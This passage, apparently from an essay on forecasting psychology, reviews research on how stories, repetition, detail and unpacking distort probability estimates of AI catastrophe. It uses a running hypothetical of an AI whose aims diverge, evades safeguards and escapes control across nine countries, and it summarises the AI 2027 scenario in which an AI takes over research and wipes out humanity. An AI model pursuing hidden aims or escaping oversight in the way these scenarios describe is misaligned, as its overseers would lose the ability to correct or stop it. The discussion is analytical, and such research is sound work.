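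Increases in plausibility correlated more strongly with increases in arousal (0.59) than with increases in ease (0.42) or detail (0.38). But a sample of 30 students is too small to show which of the three matters most, and the experiment didn't vary them separately. Szpunar and Schacter asked about plausibility because they feared that the likelihood of such specific events would be too close to zero to show any change, so their results provide little evidence about the size of a change in probability.

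Garcia Jimenez, Mazzoni and D'Argembeau, in *Repeated simulation increases belief in the future occurrence of uncertain events*, studied the same question with a more direct measure. Participants imagined events that might happen to them in the next month and rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they believed each would occur. They imagined and rated every event three times.

In the first experiment, 32 people chose plausible events that suited their plans and implausible ones that clearly did not, such as a bike ride for somebody with no bicycle. Repetition had no detectable effect on belief in either kind of event. The data were more probable if repetition had no effect than if it had one, by a factor of about 11 for plausible events and about 7 for implausible events.

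In the second experiment, 69 people chose events they were certain would happen and events they were unsure about. Belief in the certain events didn't change. For the uncertain ones, the odds of giving a higher rating were 1.75 times as great after the third round as after the first. These odds, too, concern points on a rating scale, not credences. The increase disappeared when Garcia Jimenez and colleagues took either ease of imagining or level of detail into account, so either could be part of the explanation.

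These results seem to conflict with the small effect of repetition that Lacassagne and colleagues found even for absurd statements. Differences in the rating scales may explain some of the conflict. Lacassagne and colleagues used a much finer scale. In the first experiment by Garcia Jimenez and colleagues, most ratings of implausible events were already at the bottom of a seven-point scale, where a small rise would be hard to detect.

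Garcia Jimenez and colleagues offer a different explanation. People know a lot about their own plans, and that knowledge can override a feeling of ease. They cite research by Rothman and Schwarz in which people relied more on what they recalled when the subject was personally relevant, and more on how easily they recalled it when it was not. Knowing their own plans doesn't tell people whether humans will keep control of AI, and many survey respondents may see the question as remote from their lives. Ease might therefore influence their answers more than it influences predictions about a bike ride. The research did not test this, and Garcia Jimenez and colleagues, who did not preregister their analysis, say that others should try to replicate their results.

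### Probability and the feeling of risk

During the coronavirus pandemic, Sinclair, Stanley and colleagues (2021), in *Imagining a personalized scenario selectively increases perceived risk of viral transmission*, found that guided imagination of a personalized scenario raised the perceived risk of transmission, among older adults in particular. Bulley and Schacter (2021), in *Risks real and imagined*, illustrate the kind of scenario involved with a dinner for four close friends and relatives, where one guest starts coughing and later tests positive, and the host falls ill.

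This was not necessarily an improvement, even though older people had more to fear from the virus. Age mainly increased the danger of an infection once a person had caught it, not the chance that a guest would pass it on. A vivid scenario can combine the two, and a rating of "risk" may reflect either the probability of harm or its severity. Human extinction would be so harmful that someone who thinks it very unlikely could still rate the risk as high.

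*A Terrible Future*, an article about terrorism, notes that earlier research on imagined futures had mostly measured perceived probability rather than perceived risk, and had not asked people to imagine events at a specific place and time. Imagining a specific episode might raise perceived risk by making the event more vivid, bringing it closer to the person's life, or serving as a substitute for experience. The last would be a poor guide to probability, because imagining an attack, unlike living through one, is not evidence that an attack occurred.

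Imagining a bad event may make it seem riskier partly because of the emotion it provokes. In one experiment in *The Affective Bases of Risk Perception*, 105 volunteers read about five risky situations, such as ignoring persistent medical problems. Some imagined and wrote down three bad consequences of each, while others solved arithmetic problems. The paper attributes the link between mental images and perceived risk to negative feelings and stress. But the imagining group also had to think of consequences, so they may have considered reasons for concern that the arithmetic group did not.

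### Absorption in a story

A novel or film supplies many of the images that participants in these experiments had to imagine for themselves. In 2000, the psychologists Melanie Green and Timothy Brock described absorption in a story as narrative transportation. A transported reader focuses on the story, pictures its events and responds to them emotionally. Green and Brock proposed that this makes readers more likely to adopt beliefs that fit the story.

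Researchers usually measure transportation with a questionnaire after the story ends. In one short version, people report how far they could picture themselves in the scene, how mentally involved they were, whether they wanted to know how the story turned out, whether it affected them emotionally and how vividly they imagined particular characters. Their average answer is their transportation score.

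Transportation might change beliefs partly by reducing counterarguing, which is thinking up objections to a message. An absorbed reader has less attention for objections and may not want to interrupt the story. A story can also imply its message, which leaves no explicit claim to dispute. The story about Ingrid shows a conscientious person spending three weeks on the results and finding nothing wrong, without ever stating that safety tests are inadequate.

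A reader who counterargued would stop there and ask why nobody else had checked the results, or how a research system came to be running in nine countries. The answers might lower the reader's credence in the third and fourth claims in the argument, but an absorbed reader may never ask these questions. Absorption could also make people too optimistic if the story ends with the hero shutting the machine down, because they might not ask whether the shutdown would have worked.

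Labelling a story as fiction does not reliably protect readers, since researchers have found little evidence that it makes them less absorbed than labelling it as fact. Similarly, general warnings had no reliable benefit in studies of repetition. Perceived realism may matter more than the label, and a story can seem realistic because its characters behave as people do, even if its technology could not exist.

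This research is hard to apply to forecasts for two reasons. Most studies measure attitudes, or agreement with statements, rather than probabilities. A person can become more worried about AI, or more in favour of regulating it, without thinking a catastrophe any more likely. Researchers also cannot randomly assign how absorbed readers become. They can vary the story or the instructions, but those changes may affect belief in other ways. When absorbed readers agree more with a story, some may have become absorbed because they already agreed with it.

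### Writing oneself into a disaster

In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a system that helps people write stories about how a policy problem might affect their own lives. The person answers questions about their circumstances. Language models use the answers to write an opening and plan a plot, and the person continues the story while the system suggests short additions to accept or ignore. The designers followed advice from research on transportation (being absorbed in a story), such as connecting the story to the reader's life, using concrete images and not stating the policy argument directly.

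The first experiment had 1,007 people in three groups. One group used the system for about six minutes to write about waiting 14 months for a specialist because the government had cut grants for scientific training. Another read an existing story about a girl whose cancer was cured by a new treatment. The third used the system to write about something unrelated, either meeting a celebrity or sounds turning into colours. The second experiment had 894 people and the same design, but the subject was a cyberattack on satellites, and the comparison story came from a NATO workshop.

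Ashkinaze and colleagues measured psychological closeness, meaning how near an event feels to one's own life, and attitudes to policy. The differences in standard deviations were:

| Subject | Comparison group | Increase in closeness | Increase in policy support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science funding | Read a prepared story | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Science funding | Wrote about something unrelated | 0.80 | 0.10 (not significant) |
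| Satellites | Read a prepared story | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Satellites | Wrote about something unrelated | 0.90 | 0.67 |

The effect on closeness was almost the same for both topics, but the effect on attitudes differed greatly. Participants who wrote about an attack rated the personal importance of satellite cybersecurity at 83 out of 100 on average, compared with 72 for those who read about one. For science funding, those who wrote said on average that 19% of federal spending should go to the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, and those who read said 17%.

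None of the outcome questions were about how likely anything was. The closeness questions covered whether people could imagine the effects on themselves and whether the issue felt relevant to their lives. In the satellite experiment, they also covered whether an attack felt abstract or concrete. People who have just spent several minutes imagining such effects will find them easier to imagine, so part of the increase in closeness comes from the task itself. The attitude questions covered importance, benefits, spending and voting.

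Another question, closer to probability, was whether the scenario would unfold as it had in people's stories if it did happen to them. The answer is conditional on the event happening, so someone could be sure that a satellite attack would stop their bank card from working and still think that an attack would almost certainly never happen. In the AI example, estimating what follows from losing control of a system is likewise different from estimating whether people will lose control of it.

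The differences in the table also can't count as presentation effects, because the groups didn't receive the same argument in different forms. About a third of the substantive comments from satellite participants on what had worked mentioned everyday dependence on satellites or vulnerabilities they hadn't noticed before. Some hadn't realized that card payments could rely on satellites. This was new information, like the rented machines in Ingrid's story, and a good reason to care more about protecting satellites. The NATO story also described everyday consequences, but it didn't trace them through each reader's own day.

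Writing a scenario may affect people differently from reading one. In a randomized experiment on chlamydia, participants thought themselves more susceptible to infection after writing their own scenario of how it could happen, but not after reading a ready-made one. Ease of imagining seemed to explain the effect. If this applies to AI, a forecaster who writes out a detailed path to catastrophe might be more influenced by it than someone who reads the same path in a report.

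Effects tended to be larger among people who said they were unfamiliar with the issue. In the science experiment, the system increased policy support by 0.32 standard deviations over the prepared story among less familiar participants, but did not increase it among the rest. In the satellite experiment, the corresponding increases were 0.68 and 0.47, but the formal tests supported a difference between familiar and unfamiliar people only in comparisons with unrelated writing. Participants rated their own familiarity from 1 to 7, so the ratings may reflect felt familiarity as much as prior knowledge.

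Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that closeness changes attitudes most when people have not yet made up their minds. Science funding had received about 30 times as much national news coverage as satellite cybersecurity in the previous two years, and political ideology better predicted people's views on it. But they did not manipulate how settled anyone's views were, so other differences between the experiments might be responsible. If their explanation is right, a personal story about AI should influence someone who has barely considered the subject more than someone who has argued about it for years.

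Transportation explained little of the system's effect on attitudes. Ashkinaze and colleagues combined both experiments and compared the system with the prepared stories, using a model in which closeness increases transportation and both influence attitudes. The size of each path is the product of the links along it. The path through closeness alone was 0.15 standard deviations, the path through closeness and then transportation was about 0.05 (0.37 × 0.61 × 0.21), and the path through transportation alone was close to zero.

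More absorbed people expressed more supportive attitudes, so the last figure doesn't rule out an influence of absorption. But the comparison group had also read a story, and apart from its estimated effect through closeness, the system made people no more absorbed than that story did. The order of the links is also an assumption, because participants answered all the questions at about the same time.

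The estimates for closeness also call for caution. In the comparison with unrelated writing about science funding, the estimated gain in support through closeness is 0.33, more than three times the total gain of 0.10. Either something else about the exercise reduced support by about 0.23, or the estimate is too large because people who already favour science funding also feel closer to the issue. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because it didn't randomly assign closeness itself.

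Specific details made the stories vivid but also gave people something to dispute. In the science experiment, the 14-month wait was the second most common theme both in comments on what had worked and in comments on what had not. Some participants thought the wait was too long to be realistic. Others accepted that waits could be long but doubted that funding cuts were the cause. In the satellite experiment, implausibility was the most common complaint, and one participant called the story "a bit too doomsday to be believable". Attitudes still changed more in that experiment.

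These objections may concern a detail that the conclusion doesn't depend on, a causal link that it does depend on, or the whole event. A story about AI with an unrealistic server hall is open to the first kind of objection, which shouldn't change credence in the four claims. Extra details can only make a story less likely to be true in every particular, although readers often judge a more detailed story more likely.

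Some participants became so involved in their own predicament that they lost sight of the policy. Others complained that the satellite story described the disruption without explaining how an attack had caused it or how better security could have prevented it. A story about life after an AI catastrophe could likewise make the consequences feel close without helping the reader judge whether the AI's aims would diverge or its makers' safeguards would fail. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that their system could make an invented risk feel as personal as a real one.

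### Viewers of science fiction

A national online survey in February 2024 asked 1,015 American adults how likely people were to develop two technologies familiar from science fiction: uploading human minds to computers, and transforming other planets so that people could live on them. Respondents answered on a four-point scale from very unlikely to very likely. The survey also asked how often they watched science fiction, how mentally and emotionally immersed they felt while watching it, and how closely they followed news about science and technology.

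Viewers who felt more immersed thought both technologies more likely, even after the analysis accounted for how much science fiction they watched, their age, education and other characteristics. The amount of viewing had no separate relationship with either judgment. Following science news was a stronger predictor than immersion. Its coefficient was 0.29 for each technology, while immersion's was 0.16 for changing planets and 0.09 for uploading minds.

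These are correlations from a single survey. Films may have persuaded viewers that the technologies are coming, or people who already expected them may enjoy such films more. Respondents who watched science fiction less than a few times a month received the lowest possible immersion score without answering the immersion questions, so the score partly measures how often somebody watches the genre.

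The survey also concerned whether people would develop a technology, not whether it would cause a disaster, so like the question about the mathematics medal, it bears only on the first claim in the AI argument. Even if immersion in science fiction makes people expect advanced technology sooner, it could leave their credence in the other three claims unchanged, or lower it if the films they enjoy show people keeping control.

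## Added detail and probabilities that sum to more than one

A film about a machine uprising has to show one particular machine escaping in one particular way. Each added detail rules out some of the futures that would otherwise match the plot, so it can only lower the plot's probability or leave it unchanged. This is the conjunction rule:

P(A and B) = P(B) × P(A given B) ≤ P(B)

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 4.8% chance that all four claims behind the story about Ingrid are true. If they are, the reader sees a 5% chance that the company switches the system on in the spring of 2038 and, if it does, a 10% chance that the system spreads to exactly nine countries. The probability of all this is 0.048 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.00024, or about one in 4,000. Requiring the safety team to include someone named Ingrid would lower it further, yet details like these often make a story more believable.

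### The conjunction fallacy

Tversky and Kahneman's (1983) *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* named the conjunction fallacy, the error of judging a combination of events more probable than one of its parts. In its best-known problem, Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination. When 88 students ranked descriptions of Linda by how closely she resembled a typical member of each group, 85% placed "bank teller and active feminist" below "active feminist" but above "bank teller". That order is reasonable for resemblance, but most people also gave it when they ranked the descriptions by probability. It can't be right for probability, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

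A detail can also persuade by supplying a cause. Tversky and Kahneman found that 58% of 115 students thought a man picked at random from a health survey was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than simply to have had a heart attack. When the age instead described a second, unrelated man, it could no longer help explain the heart attack, and the error rate fell to 29%.

They also tested the same idea on forecasts. In April 1982, they asked 245 students about events that might happen in 1983, and in July they questioned 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. One group estimated the probability of an outcome, while another estimated the probability of both that outcome and a possible cause.

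| Outcome in 1983 | Added cause | Who answered | Outcome alone | Outcome and cause | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A North American flood drowns over 1,000 people | Earthquake in California | Students | 2.2% | 3.1% | 0.35 |
| American oil consumption falls by 30% | Dramatic rise in oil prices | Forecasters | 0.22% | 0.36% | 0.49 |
| The United States and Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations | Russian invasion of Poland | Forecasters | 0.14% | 0.47% | 1.21 |

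The percentages are geometric means, which for probabilities this small give nearly the same result as averaging log-odds. In the diplomatic example, the odds for an invasion and a suspension together were 3.4 times the odds for a suspension, when they should have been lower. The inconsistency is larger if the forecasters believed that half of possible suspensions would involve an invasion. The coherent probability for the combination would then be 0.07%, and 0.47% is nearly seven times that.

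This experiment resembles AI forecasting more closely than the studies of trivia do, because professionals gave probabilities for rare future events. It doesn't show which estimate was wrong, since the mention of the invasion may have reminded one group of a route to suspension that the other group overlooked. Tversky and Kahneman designed their problems to produce errors, so the results can't show how common such errors are in ordinary forecasting.

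Some people may have answered the Linda problem as they did because they saw both options and took "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. The forecasters couldn't have made this mistake, because each saw only one version. But they could have estimated how likely a suspension would be if Russia did invade, instead of how likely it was that both would happen. Tversky and Kahneman tested a similar possibility with the heart attack problem. People asked what percentage of men over 55 had had a heart attack gave an average of 59%, whereas people who committed the fallacy gave 45% when asked what percentage of all men were over 55 and had had one. The conditional probability may have raised their answers, but they didn't simply give it as their answer.

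A chance to win money didn't remove the error either. In another problem, 125 students could win $25 if the sequence of die rolls they chose appeared. Of these, 65% bet on a sequence of six rolls, although they could have bet on just its last five rolls. The longer sequence looked more like what that die would produce.

Some added details should make a scenario seem more likely than others do. Tversky and Kahneman found that mentioning a motive tended to make a crime seem more likely if the motive explained the crime well, was fairly likely in itself and didn't come to mind unprompted. They suspected that the oil example had a smaller effect than the diplomatic one because anyone who imagines a collapse in oil consumption already thinks of high prices. If so, telling someone who has watched a lot of science fiction that a machine might turn on its makers should have little effect, while a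 less familiar detail, such as the rented machines in Ingrid's story, could have more.

Changing how a question is asked can reduce these errors. In a version of the heart attack problem that asked for percentages, 65% of people gave the combination a higher figure than heart attacks alone. Asking first what percentage of men were over 55 reduced this to 31%, and asking for numbers out of 100 men reduced it to 25%. Doing both reduced it to 11%. These results are one reason to ask about the steps of an AI scenario before asking about the whole.

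Tversky and Kahneman warned that relying on scenarios can also make people underestimate outcomes that can happen in many ways, each of them unlikely. It is easy to describe how a plan could succeed through a series of likely steps, but it may be just as likely to fail through one of many small mishaps. A forecaster who imagines one route to losing control of AI may overestimate the probability of that route and still underestimate the total probability of losing control.

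### How naming the parts changes the whole

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, so that two descriptions of one event can receive different probabilities. If exactly one of A and B is true, the judged probability of A is:

P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Here s(A) is the support for A, the strength of a person's evidence for it under that description. Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997), in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, explain that support may come from data, such as a homicide rate, or from an impression, such as how easily examples come to mind. Fluency can therefore affect a probability judgment by changing s(A).

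Dividing P by 1 − P leaves s(A)/s(B), so the log-odds are ln s(A) − ln s(B). Anything that doubles the support for a threat adds ln 2, or about 0.69, to the log-odds, whether it is new evidence or just a memorable example.

Unpacking means replacing a general event with a list of the specific ways it could happen. If A1 and A2 are the only two ways A can happen, and they can't both happen, the theory holds that:

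s(A) ≤ s(A1 or A2) ≤ s(A1) + s(A2)

Naming the parts may remind people of possibilities they had forgotten or draw more attention to those they already had in mind. Suppose losing control of AI has a support of 1 and its alternative has 19, which gives a probability of 5%. A survey then names two main reasons why people might fail to regain control: the system has copied itself elsewhere, or the economy has come to depend on it. If naming them raises the support to 1.5, the probability becomes 1.5/20.5, or 7.3%. If the survey instead asks about each reason separately, and each has a support of 1 against the same alternative, each receives 5%, for a total of 10%. People judge the whole less probable than the sum of the probabilities they give its parts, a pattern called subadditivity.

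Koehler and colleagues asked 115 people to judge the probability that a college student was majoring in each of four subjects (economics, political science, psychology and sociology), given one course the student had taken. The student was definitely majoring in one of the four, so the probabilities should have summed to 1. Participants judged each subject in a separate question, mixed in with questions about other students, and 108 of the 115 gave probabilities that summed to more than 1.

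The explanation is that "not economics" receives less support than political science, psychology and sociology would receive if a person considered them one by one. Let w be the fraction of that support which survives. With four equally supported subjects, each receives:

P = s / (s + 3ws) = 1 / (1 + 3w)

If w is 1, each probability is 25% and the total is correct. If w is 0.5, each is 40% and the total is 160%.

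The totals were also higher when the course was statistics or Western civilization, which fit a social science student, than when it was physics or French literature. Evidence that suited all four subjects raised their probabilities without a matching fall elsewhere. News of a powerful new AI system might have a similar effect, since it fits both a future in which people lose control of AI and one in which they keep control and prosper. Someone asked about these futures separately could raise both estimates too far.

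Medical training doesn't prevent this. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, gave 52 expert physicians the case of a 67-year-old man admitted to hospital after a heart attack. Each physician estimated the chance of one outcome:

| Outcome | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| Dies in hospital | 14% |
| Leaves hospital but dies within a year | 26% |
| Lives for one to ten years | 55% |
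| Lives for more than ten years | 69% |

The probabilities add up to 164%. The physicians overestimated both long survival and early death, so asking about one outcome can inflate the estimate whether the outcome is good or bad.

In a separate survey, 59 hospital doctors estimated the probabilities of possible causes of a young woman's abdominal pain. Half were shown a list of gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above", and they gave the last category 50%. The others were shown a list that also named appendicitis and two further conditions, and they gave a total of 69% to those three conditions and "none of the above". The average estimate for gastroenteritis was 31% in the first group and 16% in the second. Both groups knew that their answers had to total 100%, so a set of probabilities can add up correctly and still depend on which possibilities the question names.

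### Lists that make an event seem less likely

Unpacking doesn't always raise an estimate. Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001), in *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings*, asked 162 students about events such as whether a happy eight-year-old girl hated some types of pets. Some questions gave no example, while others named "tarantulas or some other types of pets" or "horses or some other types of pets". All three versions describe the same event because each includes every type of pet.

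Across the problems, the average estimate was 56.2% without an example, 57.3% with a typical one and 44.6% with an untypical one. In one problem, a tarantula is a typical example of a pet a child might hate, and a horse is an untypical one. Students who had memorized a list containing the untypical example gave an average of 55.0% when the question didn't mention it, so simply having it in mind made little difference.

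Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004), in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, again found that naming typical examples had no effect on the estimate and naming atypical ones lowered it. They proposed that people interpret a general description through its typical cases, and that an unlikely case named in the question may replace the ones they would have thought of. The original version of support theory can't account for the lower estimates, because it doesn't allow unpacking to reduce support.

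The example used in a survey about AI catastrophe could lower respondents' estimates in the same way. If the example were Bostrom's machine that turns the solar system into a calculating device, respondents might judge how likely that story is and forget more ordinary routes to catastrophe, even if the question added "or in some other way". A strange example could instead raise estimates if respondents found it better supported than the cases it replaced.

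*Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment*, by Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Gopalakrishna Pillai, also reports four experiments with 1,115 participants. Overall, participants gave higher probabilities to descriptions with diverse examples than to descriptions with similar ones. A question about whether an Italian businessman would travel to a European city could name Warsaw, Marseilles and Helsinki, or three cities in eastern Europe. By analogy, a list of AI threats that included a failed power grid, an engineered disease and a financial collapse might produce higher estimates than a list of three kinds of killer robot.

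Listing a probability for each possible cause can instead make the total seem smaller. Karmarkar and Kupor told people that there was a 58% chance of catching an infection from a flea bite. People judged the infection less likely if they also saw the chance for each species of flea, such as 8% or 10%. Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves (2024), in *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect*, found that much of this result came from a minority of participants who gave very low answers. In their own version, which analysed 192 people, those who mentioned the 58% when explaining their answers showed no effect, while the rest showed a strong one. Some participants had averaged the chances instead of adding them. A report that gives ten separate routes to an AI catastrophe a 1% chance each may therefore lead some readers to think the total risk is 1%.

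### Experts who explore many scenarios

Political experts may spend hours working out how events could unfold, whereas reading a list takes seconds. Their knowledge also gives them more ways to make each possibility convincing.

Tetlock and Lebow (2001), in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, asked experts on world politics about the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to war. The experts judged how likely a peaceful ending and a more violent ending had been at different points in the crisis. When one expert gave both probabilities in succession, the two summed to about 1. The sum was higher when the probability of peace came from experts who judged peace first and the probability of the more violent ending came from experts who judged that first.

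Support theory predicts a total of 1 when there are only two possibilities. Redelmeier and colleagues had found almost exactly that when one group of medical students put a patient's chance of surviving a hospital stay at 78% and another group put his chance of dying at 21%. The experts' total may have been higher because, as Tetlock and Lebow argue, questions about what happened and what might have happened bring conflicting causal intuitions to mind. An expert who explains why peace prevailed looks for causes that made it likely, while one who considers war looks for moments when a small change could have started it.

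A total close to 1 doesn't prove that answering both questions removed the bias. Someone who has just given peace 80% can give war 20% to make the total 1, even if the 80% was too high. Breaking war into more specific outcomes, such as fighting confined to the Caribbean or a nuclear exchange, raised the total further, and their probabilities added up to much more than experts gave to a violent ending as a whole.

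In Tetlock and Lebow's second experiment, on the West's rise to global dominance, experts again judged alternative outcomes more probable when they considered them in detail. Considering alternatives can be useful, because experts with strong general theories of history tended to reject the idea that events had nearly turned out differently. But the more effort experts put into imagining other histories, the more they risked assigning too much probability to too many of them.

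Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) describes exercises in which people worked through scenarios for Canada, including the secession of Quebec. Afterwards, the probabilities they gave to the country's possible futures summed to well over 100%. If someone's total was 160%, including 40% for secession, scaling the total down to 100% would reduce the probability of secession to 25%.

The exercise had the greatest effect on open-minded specialists, who knew enough to find a plausible route to each future and were willing to take all of them seriously. Open-minded experts were generally the better forecasters in Tetlock's research. Open-mindedness may therefore improve most forecasts but make a person too receptive to a series of well-told scenarios.

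### The dispute over *AI 2027*

The best-known detailed forecast of an AI catastrophe is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean published in April 2025. The story follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, month by month as its systems take over AI research and become far more capable than people. In one of the two endings, the company races a Chinese rival and its AI eventually wipes out humanity. In the other, the company slows down and people keep control.

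The group presented the story as a best guess at one concrete path, and admitted that predicting events in such detail was impossible. They published separate forecasts of computing power, when AI would automate coding, how fast progress would be after that, and what goals such systems might have. These forecasts allowed for a wide range of outcomes. The group considered 2027 the most likely single year for AI as capable as people to arrive, but their median dates, by which they gave it a 50% chance of having arrived, were later.

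The most likely year can still have a low probability. Suppose a forecaster gives 2027 a probability of 15%, all earlier years 10% between them, and each later year less than 15%. The most likely year is then 2027, but the probability of arrival by the end of that year is only 25%. The probability that the story's events happen in the months it describes is far smaller. A reader who remembers only the title and the plot could miss both points.

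In June 2025, the pseudonymous critic titotal published a long analysis of the group's model for predicting dates. The model allowed the length of tasks that AI can complete to grow faster than exponentially, and titotal argued that this assumption had little justification and strongly influenced the result. Titotal also objected to how people were using the model and the story together, arguing that rough models and speculative fiction are both worthwhile, but that it is a mistake to combine them and treat the result as rigorous research.

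The experiment with professional forecasters gives some support to this objection. *AI 2027* supplies a cause for each event, as the invasion of Poland did for the break in diplomatic relations, so a reader may find the whole sequence more probable than its ending alone. But the experiment used one-sentence scenarios, so it can't show how much a story as long as *AI 2027* changes readers' estimates.

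Defenders of detailed scenarios reply that detail makes assumptions easier to check. A writer can leave the difficult parts vague when claiming only that "AI could escape human control", but describing each month requires deciding when the company notices a problem, who could stop the project and why they don't. Readers can then dispute each decision. The *AI 2027* group invited such disputes and offered money for corrections and alternative scenarios. Lifland accepted some of titotal's criticisms.

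This is a good defence of stating assumptions precisely, but a weaker one of presenting them as a story. Much of titotal's critique concerned equations and code, which readers could have examined just as easily without the story about OpenBrain. The story helps most with questions the equations leave out, such as how a government would react to a warning from a company's own staff. Alternative scenarios could correct the impression that events must follow one path, but Tetlock's Canadian exercise suggests that readers may then give all of them too much probability.

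During 2025, the group moved its forecasts to later dates. By November, Kokotajlo's median was around 2030, and at the end of the year the group released a new model whose median date for the full automation of coding was several years later than before. These changes made the story's timetable less likely but, like the mathematics medal, they bear mainly on the first claim in the running example.

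### Checking the total in the running example

The four claims in the running example allow five outcomes by 2040, exactly one of which must happen. The second column of the table gives each outcome's probability, calculated from the earlier values of 0.8, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. Suppose that a researcher asks each of five groups about a different outcome, and that focusing on one outcome raises every estimate by 0.5 in log-odds, a number invented for this example. The third column shows the resulting estimates, and the last column scales them to total 100%.

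| Outcome by 2040 | Coherent estimate | Judged separately | Scaled to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds such a system | 20.0% | 29.2% | 20.7% |
| Somebody builds it, and its aims are as intended | 40.0% | 52.4% | 37.2% |
| Its aims diverge, but the safeguards detect this | 24.0% | 34.2% | 24.3% |
| The safeguards miss it, but people regain control | 11.2% | 17.2% | 12.2% |
| People cannot regain control | 4.8% | 7.7% | 5.5% |
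| Total | 100% | 140.7% | 100% (rounded) |

The answers add up to 140.7%, so we can tell they are inflated without knowing the true probabilities. Scaling them down to total 100% doesn't fully correct them. The estimate for losing control is still 5.5% instead of 4.8%, because an equal rise in log-odds increases small probabilities by a larger proportion than large ones.

Asking only whether people will lose control or keep it is a less sensitive check. Under support theory, the two answers are s(A)/(s(A) + s(B)) and s(B)/(s(A) + s(B)), which always sum to 1. If a vivid story doubled the support for losing control from 1 to 2 while the support for keeping it stayed at 19, the estimates would change from 5% and 95% to about 9.5% and 90.5%, which still total 100%.

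## When familiar stories make a threat less believable

Repetition, vivid images and added detail usually make a claim seem more probable, but a familiar story can also make it seem less probable. People may dismiss a threat because it sounds like a film, or overlook one because no film has shown it. Hearing about a harm repeatedly may dull their anger about it, and using a technology every day may make its dangers seem ordinary. These last two effects may make people less concerned without making them think the harm is less likely.

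### Dismissing a threat as science fiction

A science-fiction discount is a fall in credence caused by a claim's resemblance to science fiction. Vicsek and Pinter (2026), in *Envisioning AI futures*, looked at how science fiction affects what people expect. They interviewed 60 students of non-technical subjects in Budapest, half in 2021–22 and half in 2024–25. They asked the students to imagine a very bad and a very good future with AI and robots, however unlikely, and asked them separately what they thought would happen.

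The students found machine uprisings easy to describe, sometimes just by naming *The Matrix* or *Terminator*, and 50 of the 60 brought up science fiction unprompted. The good futures they described were vaguer and closer to the present, with robots washing the dishes. Yet most didn't expect the films to come true. The typical view was that science fiction greatly exaggerates a real problem, though six students called it entirely unrealistic and two called it highly realistic. One student first thought of *The Matrix* and *Blade Runner*, but on reflection she doubted that things would go that way.

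Many students thought the films' events plausible only in 100 to 200 years, which Vicsek and Pinter call temporal distancing. This could affect answers to any question with a deadline. A person may accept that machines could escape human control, assume that this belongs to the distant future, and think it unlikely by 2040 without considering how fast AI is improving. The films' gloom made a few students more positive about AI, which Vicsek and Pinter call a boomerang effect.

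Vicsek and Pinter suggest that people may dismiss real concerns about AI because those concerns resemble film plots. They present this as an implication of interviews with students. The interviews can't show what the students would have expected without the films, and the students may simply have judged the films correctly.

The nearest thing to a measurement comes from climate change. In *Does tomorrow ever come?*, Lowe, Brown and colleagues (2006) questioned 301 people at a British cinema before and after they watched *The Day After Tomorrow*, a 2004 disaster film about the abrupt start of a new ice age. Average concern about climate change rose from 4.20 to 4.39 on a five-point scale, or 0.21 standard deviations of the answers given before the film. But the average rating of how likely people were to experience climate change in their lifetimes fell from 5.55 to 5.32 on an eight-point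 scale, or 0.13 standard deviations.

Comments from 11 viewers a month later fit the idea that viewers discounted the threat. One called the film "so fairytale that it was completely lost", and another said it would have had more impact if viewers had known where the science stopped. However, Lowe and colleagues had no comparison group that watched a different film. The film may also have changed how people interpreted the question. Someone who thought of warmer summers before the film might have thought of a frozen New York afterwards, and given a lower answer without changing their mind about the climate.

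A better test would keep the claim the same and vary only how much it sounds like science fiction. Bingaman, Brewer and Paintsil (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, came close to this in a nationally representative survey. They varied the text and pictures that people saw before giving their opinions on developing, funding and banning AI. People supported AI more after reading a text that presented it as social progress than after reading one that presented it as a Pandora's box. The pictures made no difference, even when they showed menacing AIs from films. The political scientist Charli Carpenter similarly reports that support for a campaign against fully autonomous weapons was the same whether or not the question called it the "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots".

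These results are evidence against a large effect of film imagery on policy opinions. They are weaker evidence about how likely people thought the threat was, because the questions were about policy support. The average could also have stayed the same because the pictures frightened some people and led others to take the subject less seriously.

Science fiction may also affect how carefully people read. In *The genre effect*, Gavaler and Johnson (2017) gave readers the same story in either a contemporary or a science-fiction setting. Readers of the science-fiction version rated its literary quality lower, made less effort to work out what the characters were thinking, and did worse on a comprehension test. Someone who read the story about Ingrid this way might miss how the safeguards failed. But in *The literary genre effect*, Gavaler and Johnson (2020) used two versions that differed by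 a single word and found no difference in comprehension or perceived merit. A brief cue may therefore have less effect than a whole futuristic setting. Neither paper reports whether readers thought the events could happen.

The evidence that people find a threat less believable because it resembles science fiction is weak, consisting mainly of a before-and-after survey on another subject and some suggestive interviews. Forecasters have underestimated AI progress, but no one has shown that they did so because the correct forecasts sounded like science fiction.

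### Causes that nobody tells stories about

A fault tree is a diagram that divides a failure into its possible causes. In an experiment first published in 1978 and described in a later chapter, *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed students a fault tree for a car that won't start and asked how many of every 100 failures each branch accounted for. One group saw the full tree, which had six named branches, including the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for all other problems. Two other groups saw trees with only three of the six named branches. The researchers warned every group that the named causes probably didn't cover all possibilities.

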